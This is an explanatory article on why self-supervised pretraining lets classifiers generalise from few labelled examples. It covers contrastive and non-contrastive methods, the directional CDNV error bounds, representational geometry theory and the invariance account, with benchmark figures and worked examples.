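# Why self-supervised pretraining generalises from few labelled examples

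## What is self-supervised pretraining, and how few labels does it need?

Self-supervised pretraining is a way to train a neural network on unlabelled data, using a task derived from the data itself. For example, a program can hide part of a photograph and train the network to fill it in. The purpose is to produce an encoder, the main body of the network, which turns an input into a vector of numbers called features. Using these features, a simple classifier can often learn a new distinction, such as that between two kinds of brain tumour, from a handful of labelled examples.

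Self-supervised pretraining is useful because labels are expensive. A network may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and *Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Ericsson, Gouk and colleagues, 2021) points out that fitting them from labels alone can take millions of labelled examples. Most applications have far fewer, but raw data is close to free. There is far more recorded speech than transcribed speech, for example. Pretraining fits nearly all of the parameters on the large unlabelled set. Engineers then replace the output layers used for the invented task with new ones for the task they care about (the downstream task), and fit the new layers on the small labelled set.

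### One step of contrastive training

SimCLR, from Google Research, is probably the easiest method to follow. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) describes one training step. The step starts with a batch of N unlabelled images, where N is 4,096 by default. The program augments every image twice. Each time, it cuts out a random crop, stretches it back to full size, distorts the colours and applies a random blur. This gives 2N views, and two views of the same image form a positive pair.

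The encoder f, here a 50-layer convolutional network known as ResNet-50, turns each view into a vector h of 2,048 features. A small extra network, the projection head g, turns h into a shorter vector z of 128 numbers, and the loss works on z. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, sim(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which equals 1 when they point the same way. For a positive pair (i, j) the contrastive loss is

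$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where k runs over the other 2N − 1 views in the batch and τ, the temperature, is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. In effect this is a multiple-choice test: given view i, pick out its partner j from everything else in the batch. The program averages the loss over all positive pairs, adjusts f and g by gradient descent, and draws the next batch. At the end it throws g away and keeps f. The colour distortion matters more than it might seem to, because crops of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution, and an encoder could otherwise find partners by colour histogram alone.

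An encoder that sent every image to the same point would make all positive pairs agree perfectly. The denominator prevents this failure, known as collapse. If every z coincides, every similarity is 1 and the loss is log(2N − 1), about 9.0 for a batch of 4,096, the same as for random guessing. The loss can fall below that only if the encoder sends different photographs to different points.

### Training without negative pairs

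Non-contrastive methods don't compare different images, so they need another way to prevent collapse. VICReg penalises the distance between the two views of an image and adds two terms computed over the batch. The variance term is max(0, 1 − s) for each feature, where s is that feature's standard deviation across the batch, so a collapsed encoder gets almost the full penalty on every feature. The covariance term sums the squared covariances between different features, which stops the encoder from repeating the same information in every feature. *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (Ergün, Chandarana and colleagues, 2026) uses terms of the same kind. Barlow Twins gets a similar result by computing the matrix of correlations between the features of one set of views and those of the other, and training it towards the identity matrix. This prevents collapse because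 a constant feature cannot produce the correlation of 1 required on the diagonal.

DINO instead uses two copies of the network. The "student" trains by gradient descent, while the "teacher" is a slowly moving average of past students. Both output a probability distribution over a set of slots that have no assigned meaning, and the student trains to match the teacher's distribution on a different view of the same image. The outputs could collapse by putting all the probability on one slot for every input, or by giving every input the same flat distribution. DINO discourages the first by subtracting a running average from the teacher's outputs (centring), and the second by making the teacher's distribution more peaked (sharpening).

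Masked prediction hides part of the input and trains the network to predict it. The masked autoencoder, MAE, cuts an image into patches, typically hides 75% of them, encodes only the visible ones, and uses a light decoder to reconstruct the missing pixels. Its loss is the mean squared error over the hidden patches. MAE avoids collapse because its targets are real pixels, which a constant encoder would reconstruct badly. I-JEPA can collapse because it predicts the features of the hidden patches instead of their pixels, and constant features are easy to predict. To guard against this, it uses an asymmetry like DINO's, in which the target features come from a slowly moving average of the encoder and no gradient flows through them. The loss itself still allows collapse, which is partly why Ergün and colleagues add the variance and covariance terms to their version.

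### From features to a classifier

With the encoder trained and frozen, only the classifier remains. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, give exact definitions. Take a set of classes and draw m labelled examples of each at random. The nearest-centroid classifier averages the features of each class,

$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{m} f(x_{c,s}),$$

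and assigns a new input to the class with the closest average. A linear probe gives each class a weight vector w and an offset b and picks the class with the largest w·f(x) + b. In practice people usually fit it by logistic regression. Expanding the squared distance shows that the nearest-centroid rule is itself linear, with w = 2μ̂ and b = −‖μ̂‖².

The m-shot error of an encoder is the probability that the classifier mislabels a new example from a randomly chosen class, averaged over all possible draws of the labelled examples. The averaging matters most when m is 1, because a single unusual photograph may then represent its whole class. Luthra and colleagues define the linear probe as the linear rule with the lowest true error, so by definition it never does worse than the nearest-centroid rule, but a probe fitted to five examples per class can do worse.

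Fine-tuning uses the labelled examples to adjust the encoder as well, starting from its pretrained values. Ericsson and colleagues say the encoder is usually frozen when labels are very scarce and fine-tuned when there are enough to refine all the parameters. Fine-tuning can give worse results, as it did on average when Ergün and colleagues trained MAE encoders to tell Alzheimer's patients from healthy people. The frozen encoder reached an average AUC of 0.914 and the fine-tuned one 0.866. (AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random patient above a random healthy person; guessing gives 0.5.) Fine-tuning did better in three of the five data splits, but in one split its AUC dropped to 0.616.

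In prompting, the user writes a few labelled examples into a language model's input text, and the model answers for a new case without changing its parameters or fitting a classifier. People also call this "few-shot learning", but an explanation of why classes are easy to separate among feature vectors does not automatically apply to it. Frozen features are the simplest case for theory because the labels cannot have changed them, so whatever made a few labels enough was already present before the labels were used.

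### How large the effect is

The classic measurements use ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. SimCLRv2, the successor to SimCLR, came with a direct comparison against training from scratch. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners*, pretrained on all the images without labels and then fine-tuned on a fraction of the labels. For a ResNet-50 the accuracies were:

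| Share of labels | From scratch | Pretrained, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (about 13 per class) | 25.4% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 56.4% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 76.6% | 76.3% |

Pretraining gave a 32-point advantage with 1% of the labels and none with the full set, so for this network it reduced the need for labels but did not improve the best result. The size of the gap depends on how carefully the baseline is trained. In the same paper, a baseline trained on 1% of the labels without strong augmentation or extra regularisation reached only 12.3%.

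Larger networks gained more. From the smallest network to the largest, accuracy with 1% of the labels rose by 17 points, compared with about 4 points for ordinary supervised training on all the labels. Chen and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, since a bigger network has more room to overfit a few examples. The largest network, with 795 million parameters, reached 74.9% with 1% of the labels. It then labelled the unlabelled images, and a copy trained on those guesses reached 76.6%, the same as the ResNet-50 trained on every label.

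Those results come from fine-tuning; for frozen features, the historical reference is *Masked Siamese Networks for Label-Efficient Learning* (Assran, Caron and colleagues, 2022). The method matches a view with many patches missing to a complete view of the same image, and prevents collapse by sharpening the target and rewarding even use of the output slots. The largest encoder, with a linear classifier on top, scored 57.1% with one labelled image per class, 66.4% with two and 72.1% with five. With one label per class, it did about as well as a SimCLRv2 ResNet-50 fine-tuned on thirteen per class, and scored more than twice as high as a network trained from scratch on thirteen per class, though the networks differ in type and size.

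These encoders were all pretrained on ImageNet itself, where nearly every picture shows an object from one of the classes under test. Brain scans are a harder case. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Brain MRI Foundation Model Representations Generalize Across Clinical Tasks*, trained an encoder called BrainDINO on 6.6 million unlabelled slices, using the recipe of DINOv3, DINO's 2025 successor. With the encoder frozen and 10% of the training labels, it distinguished Alzheimer's patients from healthy people with an AUC of 0.798, against 0.850 with all the labels. DINOv3 trained on everyday images reached only 0.788 with all the labels. On a smaller dementia dataset, BrainDINO scored 0.837 with about 20 labelled people and no higher with all 195. However, the test set held only 40 people, and DINOv3 scored 0.329 on it, far below chance, so the results must be very noisy. For Parkinson's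 disease, 10% of the labels gave an AUC of only 0.549, because the disease leaves little trace on this type of scan and a good encoder can't make up for missing information.

BrainDINO was compared with other pretrained encoders, so its results do not measure the gain over no pretraining. Ergün and colleagues pretrained models on 58,781 scans, fine-tuned them, and compared them with a 50-layer network trained from scratch, using 16, 32 and 64 labelled subjects per class. An MAE variant that also penalises errors in fine detail outperformed the scratch network at all three sizes, both for Alzheimer's disease and for mild cognitive impairment, which often precedes it. The feature-predicting variant did better than the scratch network at 16 and 64 and about the same at 32. The pretrained models and the scratch network had different architectures, so some of the difference in performance may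 not come from pretraining.

In *How Much MRI Preprocessing Is Enough?*, Pang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared frozen pretrained encoders with networks of the same architecture trained from scratch. On a dataset of 495 cases, a linear probe on the pretrained encoder predicted a tumour mutation with an AUC of 0.877, while the network trained from scratch on identically prepared scans reached 0.794. The gain was much smaller for cognitive impairment (235 cases), where the pretrained encoder scored 0.676 and the scratch network 0.666, both with light image preparation. A similar pretrained encoder scored 0.753 with much heavier preparation. Pretraining therefore helps outside everyday photographs, but much less uniformly than on ImageNet.

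### Why this needs explaining

Ten labelled images, five from each of two classes, are ten points in a space of 2,048 dimensions. Unless the points are specially placed, some flat boundary correctly splits them for each of the 1,024 ways to assign two labels to them, including meaningless ones. Fitting the examples is therefore no evidence that a classifier has learned anything, and the boundaries that fit disagree widely about new images. Textbook guarantees for linear classifiers require a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of features, which here means thousands, so five per class is enough only if the features have some special arrangement.

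The loss doesn't use class labels, and SimCLR's loss even pushes apart images of the same class. In a batch of 4,096 ImageNet photographs, a picture of a dog has on average about four others of the same breed, and the loss treats them all as wrong matches and pushes their features away from its own. Yet after training, the breed is easy to predict from the features.

Access to unlabelled data alone does not explain this. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) uses a toy dataset of two intersecting discs in three-dimensional space, one per class, with 15 labelled points and up to 1,000 unlabelled ones. A standard classifier trained on the 15 points got about 70% right. Retraining it on its own predicted labels for the unlabelled points did not help. Kernel PCA, a classical method for compressing data, did not improve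 with more unlabelled points. VICReg improved and nearly separated the classes, even when its only augmentation was to blank out coordinates at random. Something in its training objective made use of the unlabelled points in a way the older methods could not.

One half of a full explanation is to name a property of the features and prove that it keeps the m-shot error low. Classifiers can work well without the most obvious candidate, tight and well-separated clusters. Ergün and colleagues measured how far their pretrained encoders separated Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, on a scale that runs up to 1. They got values of about 0.01 or less, yet small classifiers on the frozen encoders reached AUCs as high as 0.92. Luthra and colleagues propose a weaker condition, that the features vary little along the line joining two class means, however much they vary in other directions.

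The other half is to explain why training without labels produces that property. Luthra and colleagues observe that the spread along those lines shrinks during pretraining under many different objectives, but this doesn't explain why it shrinks. The explanation must also account for why some objectives do so much better than others. Assran and colleagues compared DINO and MAE encoders of the same architecture, both pretrained on ImageNet. When fine-tuned on every label, both reach 83.6%. With one label per class and a frozen encoder, DINO gets 41.8% and MAE 8.2%.

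## What must features look like for a few labels to be enough?

A single labelled photograph can represent its whole class if all members of the class have nearly the same features. Supervised training produces something close to this. In 2020 Papyan, Han and Donoho described a pattern they called neural collapse, which appears late in a classifier's training. In the last layer before the output, the features of each class's training images converge towards one point, the class mean. The means move apart until every pair is equally distant (three classes form an equilateral triangle), and the output layer comes to choose the class with the nearest mean.

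Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, used this pattern to explain why supervised networks can learn new classes from few examples. They measure it by the class-distance-normalised variance, or CDNV. Let μ_i be the mean feature vector of class i, v_i the average squared distance of its members from that mean, and d_ij the distance between the means of classes i and j. Then

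$$V_{ij} = \frac{v_i + v_j}{d_{ij}^2}.$$

A small CDNV means that the classes are tight compared with the distance between them. For k classes with m labelled examples each, Galanti and colleagues prove that the error of the nearest-centroid classifier is at most

$$8\,(k-1)\,V\left(1+\frac{1}{m}\right),$$

where V is the CDNV of a typical pair. (Their definition has an extra 2 in the denominator, so their constant is 16.) For two classes with a CDNV of 0.01, the bound is 16% with one example per class and about 10% with five. The number of features does not appear in it, so having 2,048 of them is no obstacle if the classes are tight enough.

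The bound only helps if new classes, which the network never saw in training, are also tight. Galanti and colleagues treat classes as random draws from a larger population of classes, and prove that collapse carries over to new ones more reliably as the number of training classes grows. They also trained networks on 5 to 60 classes, and found that with more training classes, the CDNV of new classes fell and five-shot accuracy rose. But new classes stayed much looser than the training classes on every dataset except one, which consisted of handwritten characters, so even in supervised networks, collapse described new classes imperfectly.

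### Self-supervised features do not collapse

Self-supervised training is even less likely to produce tight classes, because nothing in the loss pulls the features of two different dogs together. Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, point out that full collapse would leave the features with no information except the class label. The same photographs can be sorted by breed, setting or the dog's age, and an encoder that had collapsed onto breeds could not support the other two tasks. The loss doesn't use any of these labellings, so it doesn't favour keeping one and erasing the rest.

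The CDNV of a self-supervised encoder therefore tends to stay large, which makes the bound useless. For two classes with a CDNV of 4 and five labels each, the upper bound on the error is 3,840%. The CDNV adds up variation in every direction, including directions that don't affect the decision between two classes.

### Only the spread along one line can cause an error

Suppose the classifier has the exact class means, as it would with unlimited labels. A new example from class i has features z. Let u be the unit vector pointing from μ_i to μ_j, and let X = (z − μ_i)·u be the distance that the example has strayed from its own mean towards the other one. Writing d for the distance between the means, and expanding the squares, gives

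$$\|z-\mu_j\|^2 - \|z-\mu_i\|^2 = d^2 - 2dX.$$

Movement perpendicular to the line between the means adds the same amount to both squared distances, so it doesn't affect which mean is closer. Even in 2,048 dimensions, errors therefore depend only on X. The classifier makes an error only if X is at least d/2, which means the example has crossed the midpoint.

This motivates the directional CDNV, which Luthra, Yang and Galanti introduced in 2025. It keeps only the variance of X:

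$$\tilde V_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{d^2} = \frac{u^\top \Sigma_i\, u}{d^2},$$

where Σ_i is the covariance matrix of the features of class i. Unlike the CDNV, it uses the spread of one class at a time, so the value for mistaking a dog for a wolf can differ from the value for mistaking a wolf for a dog.

Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, turns this ratio into a limit on the error. If X has mean zero and variance σ², then for any positive t and s,

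$$\Pr(X \ge t) \le \frac{E[(X+s)^2]}{(t+s)^2} = \frac{\sigma^2+s^2}{(t+s)^2}.$$

The choice s = σ²/t makes the right-hand side as small as possible, namely σ²/(σ² + t²). Putting in t = d/2 and σ² = d²Ṽ gives

$$\Pr(\text{error}) \le \frac{4\tilde V}{1+4\tilde V} \le 4\tilde V.$$

If the directional CDNV is 0.02, the error is at most 7.4%, regardless of the class's shape or how much it varies in other directions.

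Luthra and colleagues show in their 2026 paper that nobody can replace the 4 with a smaller constant without knowing more about the class than its mean and variance. The worst case is a class with a small atypical minority. With the means 1 apart and a directional CDNV of 0.02, about 92.6% of the class could sit 0.04 from its mean, on the side away from the other class, and the other 7.4% exactly on the midpoint, which is the boundary. This class has the required mean and variance. If X followed a bell curve with the same variance, the error would be only 0.02%, so the directional CDNV limits the error but does not come close to determining it.

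### The cost of estimating the class means

With only m examples, the estimated means have random errors, which shift the boundary between the classes away from the true midpoint and tilt it. The tilt is usually more harmful because variation perpendicular to the line between the true means, which had no effect when the classifier had the exact means, now affects its decisions. The total spread of the classes therefore matters again, but less as m grows.

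The main theorem of Luthra and colleagues separates these effects. For C classes and m of at least 10, the error of the nearest-centroid classifier is at most

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{4\tilde V_{ij}+\left(\sqrt{A_{ij}}+\sqrt{B_{ij}}+\sqrt{R_{ij}}\right)^2}{\left(1+\dfrac{v_j-v_i}{m\,d_{ij}^2}\right)^2}$$

with

$$A_{ij}=\frac{4}{m}\left(V_{ij}^2+\frac{V_{ij}}{4}\right),\qquad B_{ij}=\frac{V_{ij}}{m},\qquad R_{ij}=\frac{\Theta_{ij}+2(m-1)V_{ij}^2}{m^3}.$$

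The term 4Ṽ is the error limit from the previous argument, and more labels do not reduce it. The squared bracket accounts for the error in estimating the means. A comes from the tilt of the boundary and B from its shift along the line between the classes. R collects smaller effects, including those of far outliers. Outliers enter through Θ, which is the average fourth power of the distance to the class mean, summed over the two classes and divided by d⁴. The denominator corrects for classes of unequal spread. It raises the bound for the class with the larger spread, and this correction also disappears with more labels. The theorem assumes that examples are, on average, closer to the estimated mean of their own class than to that of the other class.

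The proof compares the average of the margin (the difference between the two squared distances) with its variance. Chebyshev's inequality then limits the chance that the margin drops below zero. For more than two classes, the proof adds the chances of mistaking the correct class for each of the others, which is why the bound contains a double sum.

The 2025 bound had the same general form but was much looser, with a coefficient of 14 on the directional CDNV. When Luthra, Yang and Galanti applied an optimised version to two-class tasks, it guaranteed an error below 45% with 500 labels per class and below 25% with a million, but the actual errors were far lower.

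### An example with 100 directions

Suppose two classes have means 1 apart, and each is Gaussian with variance 0.02 in each of 100 directions, one of which runs along the line between the means. The total variance of each class is 2, so the CDNV is (2 + 2)/1 = 4. The directional CDNV is 0.02. By the usual standard these classes look very hard to separate, because a typical member is about 1.4 away from its own mean, which is further than the distance between the means.

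The margin has an average of 1. Adding up the independent sources of noise gives its variance:

$$\mathrm{Var} = 0.08 + \frac{0.40}{m} + \frac{0.16}{m^2}.$$

The 0.08 comes from the spread of new examples along the line, and the rest comes from estimating the means. If the margin is roughly normal, the error is H(1/√Var), where H(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x.

| Labels per class | Variance from spread along the line | Variance from estimating the means | Nearest-centroid error |
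|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.086 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.042 | 0.2% |
| Unlimited | 0.08 | 0 | 0.02% |

One label per class gives 89% accuracy, even though a single example is a very poor estimate of the class mean. The labelled example and the new example both lie far from their class means, but their deviations are spread over 100 dimensions and point in unrelated directions. Two random directions in a space of that size are nearly perpendicular, so the inner product of the deviations, which could cause a misclassification, is small.

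The same total variance can give very different errors, depending on how it is distributed across directions. If all of it lay along the line between the means, the CDNV would still be 4, but the error would be 36% even with unlimited labels. If the variance along the line stayed at 0.02 and the remaining 1.98 lay in a single perpendicular direction, the error with unlimited labels would still be 0.02%, but more than a third of the answers would be wrong with one label per class. A small directional CDNV therefore guarantees low error once there are enough labels. For a handful of labels to be enough, the variance perpendicular to the line must also be small or spread over many directions.

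The theorem's bound reflects this last condition poorly. In the example, the bound at ten labels is about 1,400%, while the actual error is 0.2%. The bound drops below 50%, the error of guessing, only at about 270 labels per class. It is this loose partly because one step in the proof treats the total variance as if it might all lie in one direction, which ignores the benefit of having 100 directions. The theorem's requirement of at least ten labels matters much less. Luthra and colleagues also prove a version with somewhat larger constants that holds from one label upwards, but with a CDNV of 4 its bound is too loose to be useful at so few labels.

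### Signal, dimension and overlap

A theory from neuroscience keeps the information that the theorem discards. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, wanted to know how an animal could learn a new visual concept from one or two examples without changing the neurons that represent images. They model each class as an ellipsoid in feature space and approximate the error instead of bounding it. The error on class i is about H(SNR), where the signal-to-noise ratio is

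$$\mathrm{SNR}_i = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{S + b/m}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{mD_i}+\dfrac{O_j}{m}+O_i}}.$$

The signal S = d²/v_i is large when the means are far apart compared with the spread of the class. The bias b = v_j/v_i − 1 is negative for the more spread-out class of a pair, which increases that class's error. D_i is the number of directions in which the class varies appreciably. If λ_1, λ_2 and so on are the variances along the class's principal axes, then D_i = (Σλ)²/Σλ², which is 100 if 100 directions have equal variance and close to 1 if one direction dominates. The overlap O_i is S times the share of the variance that lies along the line between the means.

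With unlimited labels, every term containing m disappears and the formula reduces to SNR = 1/(2√Ṽ). The directional CDNV therefore sets the final error here too, although this formula comes from a different field and a different derivation. When the directional CDNV is 0.02, the SNR is 3.54 and the error is 0.02%, as in the example.

The term 1/(mD) represents the benefit of dimension when learning a new class from a few examples. More dimensions help because they average out the peculiarities of each example. The common intuition that low-dimensional classes are easier to handle is right for a different problem, separating many classes at once. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, describe theory showing that a layer can separate more classes when each has few dimensions.

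The formula as printed in 2022 omits smaller terms that matter in the 100-direction example, where it predicts a one-shot error of 3.9% instead of 11%. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2025) adds a term for the alignment between the two classes' own directions of variation. This term raises the prediction to 7.5%, because the two classes in the example vary in exactly the same directions. Effects that fall off as 1/m² account for the rest of the gap. With five labels per class, the formula with the added term predicts 0.6%, close to the 0.7% in the table.

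Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on a ResNet-50 trained with labels on 1,000 ImageNet classes. They chose 1,000 other classes that the network had not been trained on and ran the nearest-centroid classifier on every pair. It averaged 92.0% accuracy with one example per class and 98.6% with five. With five examples, it averaged only 66% on raw pixels and 56% on the features of an untrained network. The predicted errors closely matched the measured ones across pairs, including pairs where the classifier did much better on one class than the other. For example, when distinguishing two flowers, it recognised 87% of prairie gentians but only 44% of plumbagos, which is worse than guessing. A strongly negative bias term explains this kind of result.

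These accuracies are not comparable with the ImageNet results for frozen encoders, because choosing between two classes is much easier than choosing among 1,000. The network was also trained with supervision, but Sorscher and colleagues found high accuracy and similar geometry in an encoder trained with SimCLR, and the theory depends only on the features, not on the method that produced them. It also predicted the errors of classifiers trained on recordings from macaque visual cortex, which reached 84% accuracy over 64 synthetic objects with five examples per class. *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) extends the theory to another kind of class, reporting that the formula accounts for how well networks generalise to unfamiliar rules relating parts of an image.

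Different systems can reach a good ratio in different ways. St-Yves and colleagues applied the theory to brain scans of people looking at photographs. In brain areas with better few-shot accuracy, the class means were further apart relative to the spread. In the early and middle layers of artificial networks, accuracy improved mainly because the classes came to occupy more dimensions. In both brains and networks, higher signal tended to come with lower dimension. Good few-shot accuracy is therefore weak evidence about which geometry produced it, and finding out requires measuring the parts of the ratio separately.

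### What happens during pretraining

Luthra and colleagues measured both the directional and the ordinary CDNV while training encoders from scratch on mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They used four methods that avoid collapse in different ways: MAE, SimCLR, DINOv2 and VICReg. Over 1,000 passes through the data, the directional CDNV fell from a range of 0.5–2 to about 0.03–0.125. The ordinary CDNV fell only modestly, and in some runs it rose for a while. They found the same pattern when they merged the 100 classes into ten broader groups, such as birds and marine life.

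If the classes were Gaussian and the classifier had their exact means, a directional CDNV of 0.5 to 2 before training would give a two-class error of 24% to 36%. After training, the error would be between 0.2% and 8%. Cantelli's inequality, which assumes nothing about the shape of the classes, gives an upper bound of 11% to 33% after training. The change is large enough to matter in either case, though the weaker encoders in this range would still need classes with a favourable shape to reach a low error.

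Luthra and colleagues split the variation within each class into the part along the line between two class means and the part perpendicular to it. In all four methods, the part along the line dropped quickly while plenty of perpendicular variation remained, so the fall in directional CDNV is not just due to the means moving apart. Luthra, Yang and Galanti had seen the same thing in 2025 with a variant of SimCLR, whose directional CDNV fell about tenfold. When they used labels to stop the loss from pushing apart images of the same class, both measures fell substantially.

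Luthra and colleagues then compared their bound with the measured error of publicly available encoders, among them I-JEPA and CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions. They drew two mini-ImageNet classes at random, ran the nearest-centroid classifier with different numbers of labels, and repeated this five times. At moderate numbers of labels, the new bound fell below 50% and followed the measured error, while the 2025 bound stayed above 50%. This is decent support for the theorem on easy tasks, but the image-only encoders had already trained on ImageNet, which contains these classes, and five repetitions cover very few of the 4,950 possible pairs.

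The bound quickly weakens as the number of classes grows, because it adds up the errors from confusing the correct class with each of the others. With 100 classes, even unlimited labels would guarantee an error under 50% only if the average directional CDNV were below about 0.0013, and the measured values are at least twenty times higher. The theorem therefore does not show that the geometry explains accuracy on such tasks, though it may well do so, since most wrong classes are easy to rule out and the errors overlap.

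The ranges above also don't explain why MAE did so much worse than DINO with one label for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, since MAE is one of the methods whose directional CDNV collapses. A modest difference in directional CDNV could have a large effect with so many classes to tell apart, and the perpendicular variation matters a great deal with only one label per class. To settle the question, researchers would need to measure signal, dimension and overlap for both encoders on the same 1,000 classes.

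### How one encoder can serve many tasks

Much of the variation left over from one task may be information about others. Consider pictures of red and blue shapes, half of them squares and half circles, with colour and shape independent. If the line from the circle mean to the square mean pointed partly along the line from the blue mean to the red mean, switching from circle to square among the red pictures would move the features along the colour line. That movement counts as spread within the red class, so it would raise the directional CDNV for colour.

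The size of the effect is easy to work out. Let d_1 be the distance between the colour means, d_2 the distance between the shape means, and θ the angle between the two lines. Within a colour, the two shapes form equal groups whose averages lie about d_2 cos θ apart along the colour line. Two equal groups a distance g apart have a variance of at least g²/4, and this cannot exceed the total variance along that line, which is d_1²Ṽ. Therefore

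$$|\cos\theta| \le 2\,\frac{d_1}{d_2}\sqrt{\tilde V},$$

where Ṽ is the larger of the directional CDNVs of the two colours. With equal distances and a value of 0.02, the lines must be at least 73 degrees apart. Luthra and colleagues prove the general version, in which a second task with K classes replaces the 2 by √(2K).

They checked this on small synthetic images designed so that colour, background, shape and size varied independently. In an untrained network, the lines for different properties pointed in noticeably similar directions. During self-supervised training, the typical cosine between them fell to nearly zero, within the limit set by the theory. Real labels, unlike these properties, are often related (boats usually appear with water), and the argument does not require the lines for related tasks to be perpendicular.

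Perpendicular lines also show why a useful encoder should have a large CDNV. An encoder might record nine independent yes-or-no properties, each along its own perpendicular line, with the same distance d between "yes" and "no" and no other variation. For any one property, the other eight each add d²/4 to the variance of each class. The CDNV is therefore 2 × 8 × (1/4) = 4, the same as in the 100-direction example, while the directional CDNV is zero. To reduce the CDNV for one property, the encoder would have to discard or weaken some of the others.

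With very few labels, the task can be ambiguous however the features are arranged. Someone who sees one large red square and one small blue circle, each from a different class, cannot tell whether the task is about size, colour or shape. More examples help because the irrelevant properties begin to vary within each class and average out. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (2024) derives a similar trade-off for tasks that depend on the same hidden variables. With few examples, a strong total signal matters most. With many, the remaining error comes from hidden variables whose directions overlap with each other or with noise, and further examples do not remove it.

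### What the geometry leaves unexplained

With enough labels, a small directional CDNV is sufficient for good classification, but it is not necessary. Two classes can form long, thin, parallel clouds that lie at a slant to the line between their means. A nearest-centroid classifier then makes many errors even with unlimited labels, while a linear probe can avoid errors by placing its boundary between the clouds. Finding that boundary requires estimating the clouds' shape as well as their centres, which takes more examples. Sorscher and colleagues found that other common classifiers did no better than nearest-centroid when labels were very few, so this exception matters mainly for larger labelled sets.

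The more serious gap is in explaining how training produces such features. Pretraining has to reduce variation along the lines that separate classes by more than it reduces the distances between those classes, without labels to identify those lines. Shrinking all the features equally would not help, because the distance between the means would shrink in proportion and the ratio of distance to variation would stay the same.

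## Does invariance to augmentations explain the label savings?

To make classes easy to separate, pretraining has to shrink some kinds of variation more than others, and augmentations indicate which. Engineers choose augmentations, such as a new crop or tint, that almost never change an image's class, and the loss trains the encoder to give both versions of the image similar features. Features that stay the same under a change are called invariant to it.

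According to the invariance account, pretraining saves labels because the encoder learns to ignore properties that the augmentations change, such as lighting. Suppose a classifier has to tell dogs from cats using features that respond to lighting. If it is trained on five labelled photographs of each, and the dogs happen to be outdoors and the cats indoors, it will partly learn to detect daylight. More labels would correct this, but they are unnecessary if the encoder ignores lighting. Such an encoder removes the variation within each class that comes from lighting, and if dogs and cats appear in the same range of light overall, the class means stay as far apart as before.

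### Counting the labels saved

Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations*, make this argument exact. They sort all inputs into groups, called equivalence classes, whose members differ only by changes that never affect the label. They then consider every task that gives all members of a group the same label, and ask which encoders would be best for a linear classifier, whatever the task and however many labels it has. They prove that the best encoders are exactly those with three properties:

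- All members of a group have the same features.
- A linear classifier can tell from the features which group an input belongs to.
- With K groups, the features span at least K − 1 dimensions, so that a linear boundary can split the groups in any way a task might require.

With such an encoder, one labelled member settles the label of its whole group, and the classifier can only make errors on groups with no labelled member. If the K groups are equally common, the chance that n random labelled examples all miss the group of a new input is

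$$\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^n.$$

This is also the expected error in the worst case, where the classifier gets every unseen group wrong.

For example, twelve pictures might show a triangle, a square and a circle in four colours each. The task is to say whether a shape has corners. An encoder that keeps colour has twelve groups to learn about, while one that ignores colour has three.

| Labelled examples | Worst-case error, 12 groups | Worst-case error, 3 groups |
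|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 67% |
| 5 | 65% | 13% |
| 10 | 42% | 2% |

Drawing pictures at random until every group has a label takes 37 draws on average with twelve groups and 5.5 with three. For K groups, the average grows roughly as K log K. But if the task were to separate red shapes from blue ones, the merged features would be useless no matter how many labels were available.

Dubois and colleagues checked the count on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used the labels to define the groups, which no real pretraining method could do. When each class formed one group, ten labelled examples, one per group, were enough for perfect accuracy. When they split each class into ten groups, they needed a hundred. In a more realistic test, they pretrained four encoders without labels, using augmentations from a quarter to twice the usual strength. Stronger augmentations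 reduced the number of labels needed. The first test confirms that merging inputs saves labels, but because it used class labels to merge them, it doesn't show whether ordinary augmentations merge enough inputs.

### Which information survives training

A theorem by von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, describes what an encoder should keep under ideal conditions. They assume that hidden variables generate each image, and divide these into content c and style s. An image is x = f(c, s), and augmenting it changes some of the style variables but none of the content:

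$$\tilde x = f(c, \tilde s).$$

Content here means whatever the augmentations leave unchanged, whether or not a person would consider it meaningful. The content variables may depend on one another and influence style, whereas most earlier theorems of this kind required independent hidden variables.

The encoder g outputs as many numbers as there are content variables, each between 0 and 1, and training minimises

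$$E\,\|g(x)-g(\tilde x)\|^2 - H(g(x)).$$

The first term is the distance between the original and the augmented image in feature space. H is the entropy of the features, which is highest when they spread evenly over the available space. Contrastive losses approximate this objective when each image is compared with very many others. Pulling positive pairs together reduces the first term, and pushing other images apart raises the entropy.

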